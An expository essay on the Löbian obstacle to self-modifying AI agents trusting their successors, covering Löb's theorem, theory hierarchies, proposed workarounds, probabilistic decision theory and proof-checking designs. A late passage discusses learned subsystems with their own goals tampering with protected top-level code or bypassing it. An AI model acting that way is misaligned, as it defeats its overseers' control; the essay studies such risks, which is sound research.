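| 10 | $\Box L$ | *L* is provable, since line 9 has just proved it. This is necessitation. |
| 11 | $P$ | Line 8 with line 10 gives *P*. |

The first six lines hold for every sentence *P*, however absurd, and the problem arises at line 7. Suppose the builder could prove in *T* that every action proved to reach the goal does reach it. This would cover the action of writing 3 and 5. Let *P* be the false statement that writing 3 and 5 reaches the goal. Löb's theorem then implies that *T* proves *P*. The successor might find the proof, the checker would accept it, and the builder would lose 1,000 dollars. So if *T* is consistent, the builder cannot prove the missing step.

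Adding the step to *T* as an axiom does not help either. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can construct a theory with an axiom asserting that whatever the theory itself proves is true, but by Löb's theorem this axiom makes the theory inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which *P* is a false statement such as 0 = 1. The formula □*P* → *P* then means that *T* has no proof of 0 = 1, so it states that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves this formula, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this strength therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

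### How far the theorem reaches

Löb's proof allows proofs of any length, but a real machine has limited memory and time. The obstacle remains even under these limits. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

The symbol □ can also mean "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", as it does in similar logics used by philosophers and game theorists. Ahrenbach (2024) examined several standard ones in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The best known logic of knowledge, S5, includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which is line 7 for every sentence. It also has necessitation and distribution, and introspection follows from its other axioms. If the agent can form the sentence *L*, it therefore "knows" everything, including contradictions. The standard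 logic of belief breaks down in much the same way, because it has an axiom that no agent believes a contradiction.

This is a problem for those logics only if they contain *L*. Ahrenbach argues that they should, since people can think about sentences like it. He adds that researchers already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge, in which everybody knows a fact and also knows that it is common knowledge. That example supports his argument less than he suggests. The usual logics that combine S5 with common knowledge are consistent, so their self-reference must be milder than that of *L*. But a builder that inspects programs cannot avoid *L* by using such a logic. It needs a language that can describe computations in general, including the search for proofs in its own theory, and any such language contains *L*.

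### A chain of weaker and weaker theories

Löb's theorem stops *T* from proving its own soundness, but a stronger theory can prove the soundness of *T*. Let *T*+1 be the theory that has all the axioms of *T* and, for each formula φ with a number *n* in it, the further axiom

$$\forall n:\ \Box_T\, \varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

where the subscript shows that the proofs are in *T*. A builder that reasons in *T*+1 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in *T*, because the missing step is now an axiom. It cannot approve one that acts on proofs in *T*+1. For that it would need *T*+2, which adds the corresponding axioms about *T*+1.

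Each builder must therefore reason in a stronger theory than its successor. Fallenstein and Soares work through a case where the weakest theory is ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians usually assume their proofs could be written. If the first agent uses ZFC+7, its successor can use ZFC+6, and the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches plain ZFC. An agent using plain ZFC can still act on its own proofs, and it could build a successor with a fixed numerical check like the one in the original register example. But it can't use the same argument to approve another agent that acts on proofs.

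Starting with a larger number only postpones this, and starting with an infinite one doesn't prevent it. The theory *T*+ω has all the axioms of *T*+1, *T*+2, *T*+3 and so on. A builder that uses it can approve a successor that reasons in *T*+*n* for any whole number *n*, but because of Löb's theorem it can't approve one that reasons in *T*+ω. Any single proof in *T*+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some *T*+*n*, and for each *n* the builder has a proof that *T*+*n* is sound. But it doesn't have one proof that covers every *n*. It therefore has to pick a particular *n* for its successor, and each later successor has to use a smaller number than the one before.

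The builder can start from a theory stronger than *T*+ω, such as *T*+ω+1, which adds the soundness of *T*+ω, or one of the many theories beyond it. The labels for these theories are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity, and every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. A high starting point therefore lets the builder choose a very long chain of successors, but the chain must still end. The design lacks the property that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call tiling, in which agents of a design approve successors of the same design without end.

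This countdown arises in theories built up by adding soundness axioms, and logicians have studied whether other theories could avoid it. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) report in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that one can construct artificial theories that form an endless descending chain, each proving the next consistent. They proved that no endless chain exists if each theory must be correct, and must prove the next correct, about a much richer class of statements, those that make an arithmetical claim about every set of whole numbers.

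*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) puts the boundary much lower. An algorithm can produce an endless chain of theories in which each proves that the next is right about every statement of the form "some case passes a mechanical check", such as "the successor will eventually write a correct pair". This becomes impossible if the guarantee must also cover statements such as "there is a day after which the successor never makes a mistake". So a builder might find an endless line of successors if it requires only a weak enough guarantee, but it would need theories designed for the purpose.

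### The mathematics that a successor loses

If a builder accepts the countdown, each successor can also prove less than its builder. For example, *T*+1 proves that *T* is consistent, which *T* does not prove. The lost theorems can include plain facts about whole numbers, not only results that interest logicians. The usual example comes from the sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

To form a Goodstein sequence, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next number. We write that number with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts with 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. For 4, which is 2<sup>2</sup>, the first step gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1, or 26. Since 26 is 2·3<sup>2</sup> + 2·3 + 2, the next number is 2·4<sup>2</sup> + 2·4 + 2 − 1, or 41. The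 next three numbers are 60, 83 and 109.

The numbers grow for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts with. He replaced the base at each step with the infinite ordinal ω. Changing the base then leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals has to end, so the Goodstein sequence must end too. The same property of ordinals makes the builder's chain of successors finite.

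Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence reaches 0. It also proves that such a proof exists within Peano arithmetic for every starting number. But it cannot conclude from this that every sequence reaches 0, because that would again be a step from "proved" to "true". Peano arithmetic+1 has an axiom for this step, so it proves the theorem.

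A theorem about sequences of numbers can be equivalent to a statement of trust in Peano arithmetic. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) cites a classic result that adding the soundness of Peano arithmetic in this form is equivalent to adding a stronger kind of induction, along the ordinals up to one called ε<sub>0</sub>. Goodstein's argument needs the same range of ordinals. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) reports an equivalence for a more general kind of Goodstein sequence, in which the base can grow by any rule from a large class of simple ones. Peano arithmetic can prove that "all these sequences reach 0" is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic proves no false statement of the form 'some case passes a mechanical check'".

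Suppose a program takes a starting number, runs its Goodstein sequence to the end, and only then fills in the registers. A builder that reasons in Peano arithmetic+1 can prove that the program finishes for every input. A successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot, so if it requires this proof, it must reject a program its builder would accept.

Goodstein's theorem is lost only at the bottom of the chain, since every theory from Peano arithmetic+1 upward proves it. The higher steps lose more obscure statements, and few engineers will ever need a program whose termination depends on them. A successor with a weaker theory could still be faster and much better at finding proofs. The bigger problem for a designer is that the builder wanted a more capable successor but by this argument can approve only one that can prove less.

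### Two repairs that collapse

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried several ways to avoid the countdown, and some of the failures are instructive. One idea is to change what the successor has to prove. Call an action acceptable if it reaches the goal or if there is a proof in *T* that it is acceptable:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(b) \leftrightarrow G(b) \lor \Box\,\mathrm{Acc}(b)$$

The successor may act only when it has proved that an action is acceptable. The builder can now complete its argument without assuming that *T* is sound, because a provably acceptable action is acceptable by definition. It can also approve an endless line of successors that all reason in *T*. Ideally, such a chain of approvals would be guaranteed to end in an action that reaches the goal.

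The definition gives □Acc(*b*) → Acc(*b*) for every action *b*, which is line 7 of Löb's proof. By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including writing 3 and 5. *T* remains consistent, but the builder's guarantee is no longer related to the goal.

Another idea is to keep the original goal and use an endless list of theories, *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Each has an axiom that the next one is sound, but none has an axiom about its own soundness. An agent that reasons in *T*<sub>0</sub> builds one that reasons in *T*<sub>1</sub>, which builds one that reasons in *T*<sub>2</sub>, and the indices never run out because they go up.

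This fails because the theories are too much alike. If we add 1 to every index in a proof in *T*<sub>0</sub>, we get a proof in *T*<sub>1</sub>. A conclusion that mentions no indices, such as "3 times 5 is 12", stays the same. *T*<sub>0</sub> can prove all this. So *T*<sub>0</sub> proves that whatever it proves about the registers, *T*<sub>1</sub> proves as well, and by its own axiom whatever *T*<sub>1</sub> proves is true. *T*<sub>0</sub> therefore proves its own soundness for such statements, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

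### Whether real agents would meet the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that the most straightforward formal model of an agent that trusts its successors doesn't work, which suggests that something is missing from our understanding of such agents. They do not claim that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building self-improving AI. Programmers can write and run a program that rewrites itself without any proof.

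*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the more radical view that there was never a problem to solve, because an agent can believe its theory is reliable without adding that belief to the theory's axioms. This accurately describes the engineers who trust *T*. A commenter replied that the post doesn't explain how such a belief would affect what the agent does. That objection seems right to me, because a belief that plays no part in the decision cannot justify building the successor. If the belief does play a part, we have to state the rules for using it and check whether Löb's proof applies to those rules too.

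The more serious objection is that real agents do not act on proofs alone. Fallenstein and Soares accept this, but they expect a self-improving system to use some form of logic when it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. They also expect similar difficulties in other frameworks.

An agent that reasons with probabilities escapes the proof as it stands. Suppose □*A* means that the agent gives *A* a probability of at least 99 percent. Distribution then fails, since an agent that is 99 percent sure of *A* and 99 percent sure of "if *A* then *B*" may be only 98 percent sure of *B*. The proof uses distribution twice to reach line 4, so it breaks down there. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They add that he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors, so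 escaping the theorem does not by itself solve the problem. In one of their own sketches of such a result, the trust comes from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Relying on probabilities also lets small risks accumulate over many rewrites, which proofs were supposed to prevent. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal function, the chance that at least one of a million rewrites does so is about 63 percent. But the failures need not be independent. If every rewrite relies on the same assumption about the design, the risk comes from that assumption being false and hardly depends on the number of rewrites. A builder that reasons this way needs very good grounds for the assumption, which would have to include the soundness of the successor's reasoning.

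## Ways round the Löbian obstacle and what each costs

A builder that reasons in a theory *T* cannot prove that *T* is sound, and if it approves only successors with weaker theories, its line of successors must eventually end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions in which the line never ends, one by Herreshoff and one by Fallenstein. Later proposals change the notion of trust, the logic, or the kind of agent. Most of these proposals get past the obstacle, but each has a drawback for the builder, sometimes the loss of part of the guarantee it wanted.

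### Herreshoff's descending theories

Herreshoff starts from the endless list of theories in which each has an axiom that the next is sound. That list collapsed because adding 1 to every index turns a proof in one theory into a proof in the next. His remedy is to attach a condition, or guard, to the axiom. Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> consist of Peano arithmetic and, for every formula φ, the axiom

$$\psi(n) \rightarrow (\Box_{n+1}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)$$

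Here □<sub>*n*+1</sub> means "*T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves", and the guard ψ(*n*) means that no number up to *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZFC.

For any *n*, an agent can confirm that the guard holds by checking each number up to *n*. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, this check always succeeds, so *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves that *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is sound. A builder that reasons in *T*<sub>0</sub> can therefore approve a successor that reasons in *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on without end, and no theory in the sequence is weaker than Peano arithmetic. The trick with the indices no longer works, because adding 1 to an index might turn a guard that holds into one that fails. *T*<sub>0</sub> could rule this out only by proving that ZFC is consistent.

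We can show that *T*<sub>0</sub> is consistent by adding to ZFC the axiom "ZFC contains a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged set theory is still consistent if ZFC is. In it, we can prove that some number *N* is the first to encode a contradiction, so the guard fails at *N*. The extra axioms of *T*<sub>*N*</sub> then hold trivially, which makes *T*<sub>*N*</sub> as sound as Peano arithmetic. The extra axioms of *T*<sub>*N*−1</sub> are therefore true, so that theory is also sound, and we can repeat the argument down to *T*<sub>0</sub>. If *T*<sub>0</sub> did contain a contradiction, the enlarged set theory could prove that it did, and would therefore be inconsistent.

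This argument treats the line as a countdown with *N* steps. No such *N* exists, but unfortunately *T*<sub>0</sub> proves that one does. Suppose we add "ZFC is consistent" to every theory on the list. Each enlarged theory can still trust the next, but now all the guards provably hold, so the trick with the indices works again and the enlarged theories are inconsistent. If adding a sentence to a theory makes it inconsistent, the original theory proves the negation of that sentence. So *T*<sub>0</sub> proves that some whole number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, although for each specific number it also proves that the number does not encode one.

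Because of the false belief, a builder that reasons in *T*<sub>0</sub> could approve a successor that will never write anything. If the successor is designed to search ZFC for a contradiction and write 2 and 6 when it finds one, the builder can prove that it will succeed. *T*<sub>0</sub> is consistent, so its guarantees that something never happens are still reliable. The builder will therefore not be misled into losing 1,000 dollars on a wrong pair, but it may never receive its 20 dollars.

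### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's construction lets every agent in the line use the same theory. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where it describes code that works unchanged for many types of data. The theory *T*<sub>κ</sub> contains a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number and leaves open which number that is. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow (\Box_\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1))$$

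where □<sub>κ</sub> means "*T*<sub>κ</sub> proves". So if κ is at least 1, anything that *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Induction shows that these axioms are harmless, because everything *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves is true whichever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the axioms require nothing and every theorem of *T*<sub>κ</sub> is true. If κ is 1, the axioms require that every theorem be true when κ is 0, which we have just shown, so every theorem is again true. The same step leads from 1 to 2 and so on. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it needs "if this is provable, then it is true" without any condition, and *T*<sub>κ</sub> cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

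Each agent may take an action only if it proves in *T*<sub>κ</sub> that nothing will then go wrong for κ further steps. Suppose an agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and takes over one step later. If κ is 0, the builder has nothing to prove. If κ is at least 1, the successor will act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, and by the axiom nothing will in fact go wrong for κ − 1 steps after it takes over. The builder checks the first step directly, so all κ steps are covered and its own rule is satisfied. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and no agent in the line has to weaken its theory.

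A builder that cares about only κ steps is much less short-sighted when it doesn't know κ. For example, to approve a successor that behaves well for a thousand steps and then writes 3 and 5, the builder would have to prove that κ is at most 1,000, which it cannot do. An outside observer who knows that the theorems of *T*<sub>κ</sub> hold for every value of κ can conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, but the agents cannot, because in their theory κ is a single unknown number.

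The builder also has to express its goal as a condition on each step. "The registers never hold a wrong pair" can be expressed this way. So can "The registers hold the right pair by step 100", if empty registers at step 100 count as a failure. "The registers hold the right pair eventually" cannot, because there is no step at which a successor has failed. Using expected earnings as the goal raises a similar problem. If κ might be 0, the builder has no proof that the successor's reasoning is right about even one step, so it cannot use that reasoning to show that the successor will earn anything.

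### The procrastination paradox

The trouble with "eventually" goes beyond restricting how goals can be written. An agent might, for example, have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it can press the button or leave the task to the next day's version of itself, but it may leave the task only if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed.

Suppose each version of an agent can prove the next one's theory sound, and the goal is for some version to press a button. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or leave it unpressed because it has proved that a later version will press it. Since tomorrow's proofs are sound, some version will press the button in either case, so today's version may leave it unpressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination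 paradox.

Agents that use Herreshoff's theories fall into the procrastination paradox. Agent number *n* proves that *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is sound, leaves the button to its successor, and validly proves from its axioms that some agent will press it. The axioms imply that there is a number *N* at which an agent can no longer trust its successor and has to press the button itself. No such number exists, so no agent ever presses the button.

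The countdown that these constructions were meant to avoid gives some protection here. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic+7 can leave the button to one that reasons in Peano arithmetic+6, but after seven postponements the agent with plain Peano arithmetic cannot justify another and presses it. Fallenstein's agents also press the button, because *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves no false statements about it, and would have proved one if every agent had postponed.

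The paradox does not arise for every goal. If the button must be pressed by day 100, the agent running that day can't leave the job to a successor. A reward that shrinks with time also removes the reason to wait. If pressing is worth 20 dollars today and 1 percent less each day, waiting until tomorrow is worth at most 19.80 dollars, so an agent that maximises its reward presses now, however much it trusts its successor. But a builder that only wants a task done eventually can't have both an endless line of agents that each fully trust the next and an assurance that one of them will do it.

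### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, keeps a single theory and changes the condition under which a machine may act. He considers a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence *P*. The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved *P*. The machine must still check every line of the proof before acting, although it can already predict the result. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can never act.

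Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the machine act on "*P* is provable" as well as on *P*. The machine might prove "either *P* is true or *P* is provable" when it can prove neither half. Or it might prove that every case of a general statement has a proof when it cannot prove the general statement itself, as with Goodstein's theorem in Peano arithmetic.

So Weaver adds a new predicate, "assertible", which means that a perfect rational justification exists. Written as As(*P*), it obeys the rule that *P* implies As(*P*), but there is no rule in the other direction. It also passes through the ordinary connectives. For example, if every case of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. With one further axiom, that all the theory's main axioms are assertible, the theory proves a single sentence covering all of its own theorems:

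$$\Box P \rightarrow \mathrm{As}(P)$$

Weaver then adds the rule that As(*P*) permits any action that *P* permits. This lets the machine act on its assistant's report. If its goal depends on Goodstein's theorem, it can act on that too, because it can infer from the provability of every case that every case is assertible, and therefore that the theorem is assertible.

Löb's theorem doesn't make every sentence assertible in Weaver's system, as it did when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to define acceptable actions. Applied to the sentence As(*P*), the formula yields only that a provably assertible sentence is assertibly assertible. It doesn't follow that the sentence is assertible, so line 7 of Löb's proof can't be derived. To block that step, Weaver has to give up the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so the machine cannot argue by cases from "either *P* is assertible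 or it isn't". He shows that with that law, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would make a contradiction assertible.

The drawback is that permission to act no longer rests on a claim of truth. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is ever assertible in his system, or assertibly assertible, to any number of layers, but the machine cannot use this theorem about itself. Consistency of the original theory is not enough for this guarantee. Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction" is consistent, but Weaver points out that it proves 0 = 1 to be assertible. Everything else is then assertible too, including that 3 and 5 are the right pair. An ordinary agent with this theory would never have accepted 3 and 5.

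His rule also covers only assistants that think. A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the builder must approve all its future judgements together. Each handover adds one layer of assertibility, so if the successor acts on As(As(*G*)), the builder can obtain only As(As(As(*G*))) and needs a more lenient rule than its successor. The number of layers an agent may accept therefore counts down again with each handover. Weaver keeps it from running out by letting agent number *i* accept κ<sub>*i*</sub> layers, where κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub> and so on are symbols for numbers that fall by 1 at each handover forever. No ordinary whole numbers can do that, but the whole list is consistent because every finite part of it is.

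The first agent learns that its goal is assertible to κ<sub>1</sub> layers, where κ<sub>1</sub> exceeds every ordinary number. Weaver's theorem about false sentences covers only ordinary numbers of layers, so it does not apply. The argument for approval also does not depend on what the goal is, so it would justify approving an endless line of agents that each leave the button to the next. Weaver says the constructions by Herreshoff and Fallenstein have a "nonstandard flavor", grants that his own does too, and suspects that no solution can avoid it without a fundamental change to the problem.

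### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach challenges a different part of Löb's proof, the introspection principle that line 5 needs. If we read □ as "the agent believes", introspection means that whenever an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. One might doubt that this is true of people. Ahrenbach builds two logics of knowledge and belief without this principle. In the first, knowledge implies truth and belief, no agent believes a contradiction, and an agent believes something only if it does not rule out knowing it. The second logic weakens this last axiom. If the axiom were instead strengthened so that agents believe that all their beliefs are knowledge, introspection would follow, and so would Löb's theorem.

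This can't help a builder whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like Peano arithmetic. Introspection follows from what such a theory can prove about checking proofs, so the builder can't drop it. The builder would need beliefs of some other kind, and the paper does not describe how an agent with such beliefs would come to believe something about a successor's code.

The logics also have a more basic defect, at least for the reflective agents they are meant for. They keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach insists that such agents can form self-referential sentences, and one such sentence, *D*, is "the agent does not know *D*". If the agent knew *D*, then *D* would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know *D*, which is what *D* states, and *D* is a theorem. But then the rule implies that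 the agent knows *D*, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and it does not rely on introspection. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms, but the models in his proof leave out the self-referential sentences. The belief half of the logics may avoid this contradiction, since it has no axiom that beliefs are true.

### Agents that act on probabilities

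Demski and colleagues drop the demand for a proof about every action. They ask instead whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever want to change its own later decisions. Under many decision theories it would, as a standard puzzle shows. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 45 dollars on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore rewrite itself to pay on heads if it could.

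Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit itself to before it observed anything:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here π\* is the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every observation *o*, and *u* is its utility. The expected value *E* is computed from the agent's prior, which is its beliefs before any observation. Somebody has to supply that prior, and in his essay *coherent care*, Demski counts this as a real drawback of the theory. For instance, it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

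In Dai's later version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It has no reason to modify itself, because it can already choose a policy that does whatever the modified agent would do. But it has to settle its response to every possible situation in advance, so its earlier self never trusts its later self with a decision. The formula above treats one situation at a time and leaves the other decisions open. For this version, Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that modifies nothing.

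| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as only pretending to force it when the agent would give that response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever response is best" as from the best particular response it could name. |
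| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response it would choose by considering the other situation alone also belongs to the best combination of actions. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows this decision rule, though it need not know which actions result. |

Write *V*(*x*, *y*) for the expected utility of doing *x* here and *y* in the other situation. Let *m* be an action that forces the response *y*<sub>0</sub>, let *m̂* be the version that only pretends to, and let *x* range over actions that modify nothing. The proof is then a short chain:

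$$V(m) = V(\hat m, y_0) \le \max_{x,\,y} V(x,y) \le \max_x V(x, \text{best}) = \max_x V(x, \text{chosen}) = \max_x V(x)$$

The first equality follows from fairness, and the next step holds because no combination is better than the best one. Faith in Joint Argmax then lets us replace the particular response with the description "whichever is best", and Action Coordination lets us replace that with "whatever the rule chooses". Because the agent knows that it follows the rule, this last description adds nothing to what it already believes. An earlier theorem in the paper relies on the assumption that the agent trusts its own decisions, but here that trust follows from what the agent knows about how it decides, which is the kind of reasoning that Vinge's principle requires.

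Action Coordination excludes real cases. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It loses its memory between rounds but is told which round it is in. Choosing green twice pays $10, choosing red twice pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent is 90 percent sure that it chooses red in the other round, its expected payoff is $4.50 for red and $1 for green, so it chooses red in both rounds and wins $5. If it could rewrite itself to choose green in the other round, it would do so and choose green in this one too, winning $10.

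Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to requiring logical omniscience, the ability to know every consequence of one's beliefs, although none of the assumptions states this explicitly. The agent must value its unknown future choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win, but could not have put an exact value on its next move. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which only a very idealised reasoner can handle consistently.

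### Why logical inductors are hard to tile

A logical inductor is a natural replacement for the omniscient agent. Garrabrant and four co-authors published the method in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before they are proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities as it computes. The probabilities act like market prices, and the method guarantees that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

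An agent that uses a logical inductor fits badly with updateless decision theory. Its first prices are almost arbitrary because it has had no time to think, yet under the theory it should do what it would have committed itself to at that point. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. In a variant of the coin puzzle, the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent does after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if it thinks heads is less likely than 10 in 11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Nobody has worked out how to make a logical inductor choose in this way when to update on the results of its own computations.

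It isn't even clear what such an agent observes. Its knowledge changes as it thinks, so Demski and colleagues propose treating its whole list of prices as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the agent has no price for the possibility that it will hold those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules that assign prices to these long sentences and make each change of mind look like ordinary updating. Under these rules, an agent can still be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and so give probability zero to every change that occurs.

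Eisenstat also has a limited tiling result for agents built on logical inductors. It relies on utility functions that give less and less weight to the distant future. A few decisions at a late step therefore hardly affect the utility, whoever makes them, so the result is nearly trivial unless one rescales the utility to magnify the difference those decisions make.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the most problematic assumption by letting the agent's estimate for "whichever response is best" fall short of the true maximum by up to ε. In the chain above, this error enters at one step and does not grow in the rest, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. The paper then proves that if an agent faces its choices repeatedly and learns their values from the rewards, its average preference for modifying itself tends to zero.

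The basic version of this theorem assumes that the agent's action in one situation carries no information about its action in the other. The theorem can instead require that the action the agent actually takes is the best one whatever it does elsewhere. The agent can check this condition for itself, but it may then settle for a policy that is not the best overall. Alternatively, the agent can commit to trying every combination of actions again and again, though more and more rarely. This doesn't require any irreversible self-modification, because fairness lets the agent learn the value of a self-modification from the corresponding ordinary actions. In the register example, though, the ordinary actions include writing 3 and 5, which costs 1,000 dollars each time.

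An average that tends to zero is also a weak assurance for a builder. It allows the agent to prefer a rewrite in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, provided that such rounds become rare enough, and a single bad rewrite may be irreversible. The proof also relies on the agent and its modified version sharing one set of estimates. The paper leaves open what happens if the successor has its own learning process, as is usual when a builder constructs something more capable than itself, but suggests that communication between the two might help. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe his work on a similar idea, Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems could be improved by letting instances of the agent communicate.

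### Trust in reasoning and keeping a goal

Most of this work is about trust in reasoning. Ahrenbach's logics contain no goals or successors. In the constructions of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Weaver, each successor has a rule that permits it to act only on a proof about the builder's goal *G*, and the builder can read that rule in the successor's code. The builder must still show that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. If the rule named a different goal, the builder's argument would fail at its first step, whatever theory it used.

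The theorem of Demski and colleagues is closer to the question of goal preservation, since it concerns whether an agent would want to change what it will later do. But it measures every decision by the same utility *u*, and under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent knows that its later decisions will maximise *u*. A builder with a trained network doesn't know whether the network maximises *u* and is trying to find out.

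A builder can also avoid the obstacle by never replacing the part of the system that has to be trusted. Weaver mentions this option for successors that would otherwise act on their own. The builder lets the second agent think but not act or, if the builder is rewriting itself, restricts which parts of its code it may change. A fixed top level then holds the goal and decides on every action, while everything beneath it can become more intelligent without limit. The top level has no successor, so there is no endless chain of approvals to justify. On this view, tiling research solves a problem that only a system free to rewrite all of itself would have, and a builder could get a very capable system without giving it that freedom.

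The proposal is attractive, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out. But it makes any weakness in the top level permanent, including a badly stated goal. It also works only if the top level controls what the system does. Lower levels produced by a learning process that nobody understands may contain subsystems with their own goals, some of which might be easier to reach with a different top level. The builder would then have to show that such a subsystem cannot tamper with the protected code or act through a channel that bypasses it. And since the top level cannot simply trust the lower levels' conclusions, it needs another reason to accept each thing they propose, such as a proof it can check itself.

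## Checking a proof for each change or action

A builder that cannot prove its successor's reasoning sound can still accept the successor's conclusions one at a time. The successor proposes a change or an action and attaches a proof, written in the builder's theory, that the proposal is acceptable. The builder runs this proof through a small checking program. If the proof is valid, its last line is a theorem the builder could have proved itself. The builder never has to assume that everything the successor proves is true, so this method avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem.

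Amin traces this arrangement to LCF, a 1972 program for computer-assisted proof, in which an untrusted part produced evidence and a small trusted part checked it. Lean and other modern proof assistants follow the same pattern.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Suppose a proof has 20 lines, with ten plausible next steps at each line. A search that tries everything may go through 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, which takes about three years at a trillion per second. A checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 lines is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Doubling the length of the proof squares the number of sequences but only roughly doubles the checker's work. Good mathematicians and programs search far less blindly than this, but their skill only helps with finding the proof, and the checker can stay just as simple.

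In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, came to 17 million lines of code. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, notes that the proof passed certification although no human yet understands how it works. A weak builder would likewise be certifying a strong successor's proofs without understanding them.

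The proposer does not have to be reliable either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes them try again. The checker also protects against a dishonest proposer, as long as it has no bugs and the builder chose the statement to be proved.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied this idea to a program that rewrites itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a new program, called *switchprog*, and a proof that switching to it is better than carrying on. A switch can replace any of the machine's software, including the searcher.

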